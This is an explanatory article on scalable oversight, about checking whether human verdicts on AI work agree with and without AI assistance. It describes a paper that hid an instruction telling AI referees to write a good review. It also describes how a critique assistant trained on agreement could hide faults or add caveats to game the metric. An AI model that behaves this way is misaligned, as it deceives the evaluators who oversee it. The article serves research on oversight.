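# Consistency checks across levels of AI assistance in human evaluation

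## AI help in judging AI work, and how it can shift the verdict

Consistency checks across levels of AI assistance compare the verdicts people give on AI work, such as a program, a mathematical proof or a piece of medical advice, when they have little help from AI and when they have more. A consistency check tests whether several answers can all be right together, so people can run it without knowing which answers are right. These checks are part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Many proposals in the field have people use AI assistants to judge other AI systems, but the judge may end up with the assistant's opinion instead of a better one of their own.

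### How human verdicts train AI systems

Developers use human verdicts to train AI systems and later to test the finished systems. A common kind of verdict is the preference comparison, in which an evaluator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answers evaluators will prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This chance is 50% if the two numbers are equal and about 88% if A's number is higher by 2. Developers then train the main system by reinforcement learning. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

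Reward modeling is attractive because evaluators only have to recognise a good result, not know how to do the task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base the approach on the assumptions that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions to the second assumption, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be no easier than finding it. They think judging is easier again if the user also demands an explanation.

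A reward model learns to predict which outputs evaluators will pick. If evaluators make systematic mistakes, the reward model learns to predict those too, and the main system earns a high score for producing the outputs they wrongly pick. Even a small gap between the reward model and the real goal can matter a great deal. Leike and colleagues reprint a demonstration from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a fresh agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. The game score exposed this failure, but most of the work people want from AI has no comparable score.

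### Work that is too hard to judge

People cannot judge some work without help. Leike and colleagues say this is usually because the work is extremely technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network, or because its effects arrive late, like those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. An evaluator who cannot check such work properly will still prefer one answer to another. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws of the kind people tend to overlook.

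On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the papers run to over 100 pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that only 127 solved problems came with formal code, which lets a computer check each step of the reasoning. In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such code, written in the language Lean. For the rest, readers have to rely on human judgment or on AI.

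Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release, because a single sign error had invalidated an argument on which two of them depended, and revised fourteen others. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found one with a Lean proof. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, was more optimistic, arguing that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so the verification must be fairly good or they would have found many more by now. This argument has some merit, but it counts for little until people have read the papers, and Hindustan Times expected mathematicians to need years to work out what the release contains.

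A computer can confirm that formal code runs without errors, but somebody still has to judge whether the code and the written paper make the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge studied an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

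### Recursive reward modeling

If people cannot judge the work alone, perhaps AI can do part of the judging. Leike and colleagues call their version of this idea recursive reward modeling. It goes like this:

1. People judge work that they can judge unaided. Developers train a first agent, A₁, on those verdicts.
2. A₁ helps people judge harder work. It may summarise long material, supply background or solve small problems that the person hands over. Developers train A₂ on the resulting verdicts.
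3. A₂ helps people judge work that is harder again, and so on. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ assists the people whose verdicts train agent Aₖ.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel in full to score it would take people far too long, so assistants extract the plot, check the grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, which is why people can train the assistants to do them.

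The scheme works only if helping to judge a piece of work is easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues give the standard example from programming, that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. Leike and colleagues make a similar point in logical notation. Without an assistant, the agent proposes a piece of work x and the user checks whether it has some property φ(x). With an assistant, the user can handle claims of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is an x such that φ holds for every y. For example, x could be a program, y an input, and φ(x, y) the claim that the program handles the input correctly. No person can try every input, but if the assistant finds the one most likely to break the program, the person has to check only that one.

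If an assistant misses the input that exposes a fatal flaw, the person ends up confident and wrong. The same happens if the assistant could recognise the flaw but doesn't mention it. Measurements by Saunders and colleagues suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. Dividing up the evaluation can also fail. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction.

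Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by the assistant Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger errors in Aₖ, the agent it helps evaluate, or whether developers can arrange the training so that errors shrink. If the errors stay within bounds, they suggest, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is sound, because the unaided human verdict is sound and each step preserves that soundness. As k grows, however, the person does less of the evaluation, and each new agent is further removed from anything a person checked alone. Leike and colleagues also allow that the agents may share parameters or even be copies of one model, in which case the assistant may well have the same blind spots as the system whose work it examines.

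### Levels of help in one code review

Suppose a model has written a 6,000-line change to the program a pharmacy chain uses to screen prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A reviewer has to say whether the change is safe to release and how confident she is, for example "safe, 80%". Her assistance level is the amount of AI help she has.

- Level 0: no help. She reads the code herself, slowly where it looks dangerous and quickly elsewhere.
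- Level 1: a written critique. A model lists suspected faults with their line numbers, and she looks up each one.
- Level 2: a critique plus search and tests. The model also searches the company's other code and the drug documentation, then writes tests and runs them. She reads the results and repeats a few of the tests.
- Level 3: a team of models that developers trained on verdicts from levels 1 and 2. One model divides up the review, several examine the parts, and another looks for holes in their findings. She receives a two-page report and decides.

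Her verdict and stated confidence are an unassisted judgment at level 0 and an assisted judgment at any higher level. At level 3 she may well know more about the change than she did at level 0, although she has seen much less of it herself.

### Three reasons for a changed verdict

Suppose she calls the change safe at level 0 and unsafe at level 1. What happened in between?

She may have received a correction. The critique pointed to a line that rounds very small doses down to zero, and she confirmed that it does. The help served its purpose by replacing a wrong verdict with a right one. Experts need corrections too. In February 2026 OpenAI released its attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a test in research mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof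 claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company accepted that one proof it had been confident in was incorrect. Humans gave the feedback in that case, but a good critique from a model would have the same effect.

The helper may also have introduced an error. Perhaps the rounding line is harmless because another part of the program has already converted the dose into smaller units, and the helper missed this. The reviewer does not know that part of the code and accepts the fluent critique. A helper can also miss a real fault, and its clean report then settles doubts that she was right to have. Using a helper can even make it easier for others to mislead her deliberately. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper, since retracted, that contained an instruction to AI reviewers to write a good review, placed inside a figure in tiny type of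 the same colour as the graph. The instruction was a risk only to referees who passed the paper to a language model, since a referee reading it alone would probably have missed it.

Finally, the reviewer may have changed what she wants. Suppose she used to reject any code that a colleague could not follow. The critiques list faults but never mention readability, and after some months she stops asking for it. She now approves changes she would once have sent back, though she has not misread the code. Her verdicts would look the same whether she had concluded that readable code matters less when models maintain it, or had lost the habit without deciding to and would be annoyed to find out.

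Drift is a change in verdicts, caused by the help or by exposure to AI, that moves them away from the truth or from what the person intends. A change for the better is a correction. On a factual matter, it would help to have the ground truth, meaning the correct answer whether or not anyone can establish it, to tell the two apart. Often nobody can establish it, at least in time. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and she reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". If a reader stopped believing that result on this advice, the change of mind would look the same whether it was a correction or a mistake taken over from the model.

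### Sandwiching, and what to do without experts

Researchers can get the missing ground truth from people who know more. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) develop a design for this called sandwiching, which they credit to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who could not do the task reliably alone, try to get reliable results from a model that has more knowledge than they do and that they have no reason to trust. They may not use any help from the experts, including written material. The experts only score the outcome at the end. In the pharmacy case, the non-expert could be a good programmer who knows no pharmacology, and the expert a pharmacist who can also read code.

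Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with people who have no medical training and must get sound medical advice out of a language model. They suggest that these people might first try accepting only answers that the model gives consistently and with consistent evidence, though this is not guaranteed to work. This is a consistency check on a model's answers rather than on a person's verdicts. The experiment was simpler than the full design. Participants could only chat with the model, and the answer keys of two existing question sets replaced the experts. Participants did better with the model's help than they had done unaided, and better than the model did alone.

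Sandwiching needs someone more capable than the model to do the scoring, and there may be no such person. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, rests on firm mathematical footing. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. With work like this, even the best available experts may be in the position of the non-experts in a sandwiching study, but with nobody more capable to check their verdicts.

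Evaluators can still compare their verdicts with one another. To exclude guesses, the comparison keeps only cases where the evaluators at both assistance levels state confidence above a threshold, say 90%. Suppose a reviewer says "safe, 95%" at level 0 and "unsafe, 95%" at level 3 about the same change. At least one of the two verdicts is wrong, unless she has come to mean something different by "safe", and she can know this without knowing whether the change is safe. The agreement rule requires that verdicts match wherever people with less AI help and people with more AI help are both confident.

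## The rule that verdicts with more and less help must agree

Under the agreement rule, a verdict someone reached alone can count against a verdict the same person reached with help, even though people use help because they expect to judge better with it. Defenders of the rule can argue that the verdicts people give alone and with confidence are the best record of what they mean by "safe", "correct" or "good". Help can extend that record to work they could not judge alone. But if help reverses a verdict they were sure of, someone should find out why before anyone relies on the new one.

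### The case for the confident unaided verdict

The position is strongest on questions of what people want. In the blog post *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues claim that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. After a reader objected, they restated the claim more carefully, saying that people are "definitionally the source of information about human values", although it may be hard to get that information from them. If no human would endorse an AI system's action, even under the best conditions for judging it, then the action is not in line with human values.

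This shows that developers must consult people, not that people must answer alone. The best conditions for judging might well include a good assistant. Defenders of the rule therefore need a further premise. A decent one is that once a reviewer has read a critique, nobody can easily tell how much of her verdict comes from it. Developers may also have trained the helper on human approval, in which case it has learned what people find convincing as well as what is true. The critique can't have influenced the verdict she wrote down before seeing it.

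The rule also tests the induction argument for recursive reward modeling. If assisted reviewers contradict confident verdicts from level 0, either those verdicts were unsound or some step in the chain failed to preserve their soundness. Jan Leike, who was first author on the paper that made the argument, later asked for something similar in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted people to be able to get back to the ground truth through recursive human judgments, by evaluating each assistance task separately before using that assistance on the harder task.

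The rule only determines who must explain a disagreement, so accepting it doesn't require believing that unaided verdicts are infallible. When the pharmacy reviewer confirmed the rounding fault, she checked the explanation for the disagreement herself. If a team of models instead reported that the change was unsafe, and she could not find or follow the fault, her earlier "safe, 95%" would still be evidence against the report, though perhaps not very strong evidence. The hardest case for this position is a true explanation that no unaided person can follow.

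### Proposals that come close to the rule

The agreement rule appears to have no single published source. Its parts come from several related proposals, most of which had a somewhat different purpose.

Leike's 2022 post describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately make a model's response better or worse. They then measure how accurately and quickly people can evaluate the two versions with different forms of assistance, keeping the evaluators and the model the same. Because the researchers made the change, they know which version is better. Under the agreement rule, people compare verdicts in much the same way, but without a known answer.

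The confidence filter comes from Ansh Radhakrishnan's LessWrong post about combining methods of oversight. In the post, a rater compares two responses, may ask the model to critique both, and records a preference and a level of confidence. Developers then train the reward model only on the comparisons where the rater was confident. The rule instead uses confidence to select test cases.

The rule is most similar to two validation schemes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, December 2023). In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers fine-tune a large model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope that it learns what the supervisor was trying to label, without the supervisor's mistakes. The experiments behind the post used small models as supervisors, but the plan was to use people eventually. People could give true-or-false labels to questions they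 can answer, and the large model might then apply the same idea of truth to questions they cannot answer.

In one of Leike's schemes, developers train their best model with scalable oversight and then test it against a reward model that generalizes from human labels. In the pharmacy example, reviewers would judge many code changes small enough to assess without AI help. Developers would train a large reward model on those verdicts and use it to score the 6,000-line change, which was written by a system trained on assisted verdicts. A low score would mean that training on unassisted verdicts and training on assisted verdicts had led to conflicting judgments of this code.

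In the reverse scheme, developers train the system against the reward model that generalizes from human labels. The finished system then acts as both the agent that does the work and the assistant that helps people examine it. If the assistant helps people find problems, the reward model has missed something.

Leike is not a fan of relying on generalization in tasks that people cannot evaluate, which he thinks is a risky "leap of faith". Using it only to test a system is safer, because a bad generalization then produces a false alarm or a missed problem but doesn't shape the system. He also notes that nobody had yet studied how well a reward model that relies on such generalization stands up to optimization.

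Both of Leike's schemes compare a model trained one way with a judgment obtained the other way, whereas the agreement rule compares two human verdicts on the same output. Disagreements under the rule are therefore easier to interpret. If the generalized reward model gives the pharmacy code a low score, the cause may be the reviewers' labels, the generalization from small changes to large ones, or the assisted training. If one reviewer says "safe" alone and "unsafe" with help, generalization cannot be the cause. However, the rule covers only outputs that somebody can judge confidently alone, while Leike's schemes are also meant for outputs that nobody can.

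### The violation rate

For each output x, let J₀(x) be the verdict at level 0 and Jₖ(x) the verdict at level k, with stated confidences c₀(x) and cₖ(x). Choose a threshold t, such as 90%. The jointly confident cases are the set

S = {x : c₀(x) ≥ t and cₖ(x) ≥ t}

and the violation rate v is the share of S on which the two verdicts differ:

v = |{x ∈ S : J₀(x) ≠ Jₖ(x)}| / |S|

Strictly, the rule requires v = 0. In practice, an evaluator would have to tolerate a small nonzero v, because people sometimes press the wrong button or judge less carefully than usual.

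Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 outputs, once alone and once with help. They are confident about 400 alone and about 800 with help. They are confident both times about 380, and their verdicts differ on 19 of those, so the violation rate is 19/380, or 5%. The rule does not apply to the other 620 outputs. These include 420 about which the reviewers are confident only with help, which are presumably why the company wanted the help.

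How much error does a violation rate of 5% imply? Take yes-or-no verdicts, and let e₀ and eₖ be the shares of S on which the unassisted and the assisted verdicts are wrong. Let b be the share on which both are wrong, which is the rate of shared error. With only two possible verdicts, they differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The unassisted verdict is the only wrong one on a share e₀ − b of the cases, and the assisted verdict is the only wrong one on a share eₖ − b. Adding the two gives

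v = e₀ + eₖ − 2b

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same relation for programs that sort items into two classes, but in terms of the rate at which two programs agree, 1 − v.

Since b cannot be negative, e₀ + eₖ is at least v, so the larger of the two error rates is at least v/2. In the example, either the unassisted or the assisted verdicts are wrong on at least 2.5% of the jointly confident cases.

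A defender of the rule can use the equation to limit how often assisted verdicts are wrong. Shared error cannot exceed either error rate, so e₀ and eₖ differ by at most v, which means that eₖ ≤ e₀ + v. If confident unaided verdicts are wrong no more than 2% of the time, a violation rate of 5% guarantees that the assisted verdicts on the same cases are wrong no more than 7% of the time. The 2% has to come from the first position's claim about unaided verdicts, because it cannot be derived from the violation rate.

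With more than two possible verdicts, both bounds still hold, but the exact equation does not, because two wrong verdicts can differ.

### What the same 5% can mean

One equation with three unknowns leaves a lot open. All of these cases produce a violation rate of 5%:

| What happened | Unassisted verdicts wrong (e₀) | Assisted verdicts wrong (eₖ) | Both wrong (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help corrected every mistake | 5% | 0% | 0% |
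| The help introduced every mistake | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| The two verdicts shared most mistakes | 11% | 10% | 8% |

The 19 disagreements could all be cases where the help corrected a mistake, or cases where it introduced one. In the bottom row, reviewers gave the same wrong verdict twice on about 30 of the 380 outputs, and the comparison gives no reason to recheck them.

Agreement is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper with the same main title, start from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. How much more likely depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In the bottom row, the assisted verdicts are right on 90% of the jointly confident cases. When the unassisted verdict agrees, they are right on about 92%, so agreement adds very little. If the two kinds of verdict had the same error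 rates but made their mistakes independently, agreement would raise the figure to almost 99%.

A third source of verdicts can help if its errors are also independent. Platanios and colleagues show that when three classifiers have independent errors and are each better than chance, their three error rates can be calculated exactly from the three rates at which pairs of them agree. For example, if each pair disagrees on 5% of cases, each classifier is wrong on about 2.6%. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies without using any known answers.

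They also have a method for classifiers whose errors may depend on each other. Many combinations of error rates then fit the same agreement rates, and the method picks the combination in which the errors are closest to independent. That seems reasonable if the classifiers use different evidence, as in their example of a system that sorts noun phrases into categories, where one classifier uses the spelling of the phrase and another uses the words around it. It is a dangerous choice for a reviewer and her assistant, because the main worry about assisted judgment is that the mistakes are not independent. A preference for independence would favour the top two rows of the table over the bottom one, whatever had happened.

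### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose a company finds no violations in 300 jointly confident cases. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore rule out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% level, but not a rate of about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no violations. If 38% of outputs are jointly confident, as in the example, reviewers would have to judge nearly 8,000 outputs twice. With 19 violations in 380 cases, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 3% to 8%.

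These figures assume independent cases. Three hundred functions from six programs are not 300 independent cases if each program has a single author who repeats the same mistake. A small violation rate can also hide a serious problem. A helper that is wrong only about one rare drug could pass a very large random sample and still be wrong every time that drug comes up. An evaluator worried about this should deliberately test cases with that drug and report them separately from the random sample.

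### Audit, gate or training penalty

The same number can have very different effects depending on what an organisation does with it.

When the rule is used as an audit, a violation triggers a review. Someone with more time or expertise works out which verdict was wrong on each of the 19 outputs where the verdicts differ. This uses fairly little scarce expertise. It also shows the company which of the top two rows of the table it is closer to, because the review separates the cases where only the unassisted verdict was wrong from those where only the assisted verdict was. The difference between the two counts, divided by 380, is the difference between e₀ and eₖ. Shared error remains unknown unless the expert also reviews some of the 361 outputs on which the verdicts agree, so a sensible audit would include a random sample of these.

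Developers can use the violation rate as a gate for moving to the next level of assistance. For example, they might refuse to train on level 3 verdicts until the rate is below 2%. But a helper that corrects many confident mistakes fails this test. The gate works better if it counts only violations that reviewers have not traced to a mistake in the unassisted verdict, though someone then has to investigate the violations.

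Developers may also retry a gate until a helper passes by chance. Suppose a helper passes if it produces no violations in 100 jointly confident cases. A helper with a true violation rate of 2% will pass about 13% of the time. If developers try ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%. This can happen without any cheating if developers keep revising the helper until it passes. Fixing the threshold, the cases and the number of attempts in advance would help.

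Developers might train the assistant to reduce the violation rate v by subtracting λv from its reward, where λ is the weight they put on agreement. Training on agreement has a precedent in co-training, a 1998 machine learning method that Platanios and colleagues mention. It trains two classifiers partly by forcing them to agree on unlabelled examples. Unlike those classifiers, which don't communicate with each other, an assistant talks to the person whose verdict determines its reward.

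In the top row of the table, reviewers working alone are wrong on 19 of 380 outputs, and the assistant corrects every one, for a violation rate of 5%. Suppose the assistant then learns not to point out those 19 faults. The unassisted and assisted verdicts are now both wrong on the same 5% of outputs, so shared error is also 5%. This gives v = 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, which removes the penalty even though the assisted verdicts are worse than before.

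The assistant could also get the same result by adding enough caveats to its critiques of those 19 outputs that the reviewers' confidence falls below 90%. The 19 cases then leave the jointly confident set, and no violations remain among the other 361. An auditor might notice that the set had shrunk, but training would not discourage this trick unless developers had anticipated it and penalised it too. In his 2022 post, Leike warns that no metric withstands optimization indefinitely, and he expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point. He also thinks that some metrics are useful for a while. The violation rate could be one of them, but it will stay useful for longer if developers don't train the assistant on it.

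### Fair comparisons, and what radiologists have learned

Measuring a violation rate requires two verdicts on the same output, neither influenced by the other. Radiologists have had to solve this problem for years to find out whether software that marks suspicious areas on a scan improves their readings. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates such software, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a well-controlled design that limits bias, especially if the study takes place away from the clinic.

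*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared how 61 readers from 17 countries judged prostate scans from 360 men with and without AI help. The study divided the readers and the scans into six groups, so each reader judged 60 scans. In the first session, readers judged half their scans with AI help and half without, in alternating blocks. The help was a map of suspected tumours and a score from 1 to 10. At least four weeks later, they judged the same scans in a new order, with AI help only for those they had first judged without it.

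Biopsies, surgery or at least three years of follow-up showed which men had significant cancer, so the researchers could score both sets of readings. AI help raised the share of cancers that readers caught from 94.3% to 96.8%, and the share of cancer-free men they cleared from 46.7% to 50.1%. Of the 3,660 pairs of readings, 278 went from negative to positive with help and 330 from positive to negative, so the verdict changed in about 17% of pairs. That figure includes every doubtful scan, and the readers did not state their confidence in the verdicts, so it does not measure how often they violated the agreement rule.

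The study allows a rough estimate of how many errors a check for agreement can miss. From the average figures, readers were wrong on about 37% of scans alone and 34% with help. (Most of these errors were false alarms, since the study counted even an equivocal score as positive.) Putting these numbers and the 17% into the equation for v gives a shared error of about 27%, which means readers were wrong both times on roughly a quarter of the scans. Of the 608 changed verdicts, about 360 must have gone from wrong to right and about 250 from right to wrong. A check for disagreement would have flagged all of these changes but missed the shared errors, which outnumbered them. The confidence filter might change these estimates a lot, but they are still a reason not to read too much into agreement.

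Random order matters because people remember cases they have already judged. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a study of 30 brain scans, physicians always worked with AI first and alone three weeks later, so that any memory of the cases would help the unaided session and the study would be less likely to exaggerate the benefit of AI. That order is sensible for measuring benefit but a poor choice for the agreement rule, because a physician who remembers what the AI marked no longer gives an unassisted judgment, and the memory probably makes the two verdicts agree more than they should. Putting the unaided session first has a similar problem, because people may stick to their earlier verdicts. If half the cases are randomly assigned to each order, researchers can at least compare the two orders to see whether memory makes a difference.

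The FDA lists timing as one of the things that may affect results, such as whether the doctor sees the software's marks from the start or only after an unaided reading. A company could collect both verdicts quickly by asking a reviewer for her opinion, showing her the critique and asking again, but she would remember her first answer and might defend it.

Researchers can also test the agreement rule by planting mistakes in the help, which gives them a few cases with known answers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Nine readers judged the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, without knowing the study's design or the mix of cases. In code review, for example, if reviewers confidently accept a false critique of code they had confidently and correctly approved,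 the rule should catch it, and researchers can check whether it does.

Using separate evaluators avoids the memory problem altogether. The paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which shares its title with the blog post, describes ten experiments on checking the factual accuracy of AI output, one without assistance and nine with different kinds of it. Each participant took part in only one experiment. The experiments averaged 72 participants, each rating about 36 examples. In another project, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raters judged each item without help and with two kinds of help. The researchers also adjusted the stated confidences to match how often raters were right. Such data would be almost enough to compute a violation rate, but the researchers used them to choose between the human's answer and the AI's.

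The drawback of separate evaluators is that people disagree even without AI. Leike reports that two people who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only about 70–80% of the time. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. The confidence filter is worth keeping because clear cases are likely to produce less disagreement, but they will still produce some.

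So the trial also needs to compare two unassisted verdicts. If the company uses separate evaluators, two of them should judge each output alone. If it uses the same people twice, some of them should work alone both times, a group that Twilt and colleagues did not include. Suppose two unassisted verdicts differ on 14 of 380 confident cases, and an unassisted and an assisted verdict differ on 19. The extra five could easily be chance, so the company would have little reason to blame the help for the 5% violation rate.

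## Logical consistency tests as proof of error

An unaided verdict counts as evidence against an assisted one only if people place some trust in unaided verdicts. A logical contradiction reveals an error without that assumption. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one number is wrong, because no team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage. Anyone can see this without an opinion on Argentina's chances. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example to propose consistency checks for AI systems that are better than people at the task being evaluated.

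### The form of the test

Fluri and colleagues use two conditions, P on the inputs and Q on the answers. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which may be unknown. A consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

In the football example, P holds if the event in x₁ cannot happen without the event in x₂, and Q is y₁ ≤ y₂. The tester looks for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) violate Q. Since the true answers satisfy Q, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong, though the proof does not show which one.

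A single violation proves an error, but proving that a model never breaks a rule is usually infeasible. The violation can also set a lower limit on the size of the error. If Q requires two numbers to be equal and the model's numbers differ by d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more, for the same reason that the larger of two error rates must be at least half the violation rate.

The method comes from software testing. Testers normally need an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, but some programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from x to y is as long as the shortest route back, so the tester can run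 the program in both directions and compare the lengths.

Chen and colleagues chose this comparison to catch a particular bug. If the program fails to update its distances properly as it works outwards from the starting point, it will most likely go wrong differently when it starts from the other end, and the two lengths will differ. A bug that added the same amount in both directions would go undetected. The test works only if the two runs make different mistakes, and the same is true of the agreement rule.

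Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They extend it to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to find. They keep mainly to rules that hold without exception, so they may miss some errors, but each violation they find should be a real one.

### Chess engines that contradict themselves

Chess was the obvious place to start, because engines already play far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but even a grandmaster may be unable to say whether an engine has judged a middle-game position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that gives each position a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

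- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
- Recommended move: playing the move that the engine itself considers best should leave the evaluation almost unchanged.
- Mirrored position: if White and Black exchange positions, the evaluation should be the same for the player who now has the same situation.
- Board transformation: if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.

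The board transformations used 200,000 positions without pawns, which were randomly generated because they are rare in real games. The other checks each used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions on which the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
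| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small discrepancies are common and large ones are very rare, but the evaluation still changed by more than half the distance from a draw to a win or a loss on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09%). Some of these errors could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move was made, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

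Leela's evaluations become more consistent with more search. Leela evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations, 400 of them in the main experiments. With no search beyond the position itself, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. This fell to 0.2% with 400 continuations and 0.03% with 3,200. Across the discrepancy sizes with enough cases to compare, eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

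Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures. Their genetic algorithm took the boards with the largest discrepancies, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. With Leela searching 1,600 continuations, it found discrepancies above 0.75 on between 0.08% and 0.2% of boards in three runs, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. It found fewer discrepancies above 0.05 than random sampling did. The method suits testers worried about rare, severe failures, but its rates don't measure how often the engine fails in ordinary play.

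Another leading engine, Stockfish, failed all four checks too. An older version with a hand-written evaluation function was more consistent than the newer neural version on most of them, but it had searched about fifty times as many positions to reach the same playing strength. When both searched the same number of positions, the older version was no longer more consistent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes later work on Stockfish in which deeper search and positions from real games made the engine much more consistent. In that work, the discrepancies for each position disappeared beyond a certain search depth. Many of the contradictions therefore probably come from stopping the search early, and a user could remove them by letting the engine search longer.

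Fluri and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust these engines' decisions to be correct. This is fair if "correct" means correct every time, but no human player meets that standard either, and Leela beats all of them. A contradiction proves that a particular answer is wrong, but whether the system is good enough to use depends on how often and how badly it is wrong, and on what the alternative is.

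### Forecasts and bail decisions

The truth of a forecast is unknown until the event happens. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, then leading models, 380 sets of related questions. They gave each set a violation score ε from 0 (no violation) to 1, and called a violation strong if ε was above 0.2.

- Negation: the probabilities of an event A and of its opposite must add up to 1. Here ε = |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of 175 pairs.
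- Paraphrase: different wordings A₁, A₂, … of one question must get the same answer. Here ε is the largest difference |Pr(Aᵢ) − Pr(Aⱼ)|. The rate was 12.5% of 104 questions.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can only move one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. Here ε = (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow, and equals 1 if the order is perfect. The rate was 16.0% of 50 questions.
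- Bayes' rule: for two events, Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) must equal Pr(B given A) × Pr(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen together. Here ε is the square root of the difference between the two products. The rate was 58.8% of 51 sets.

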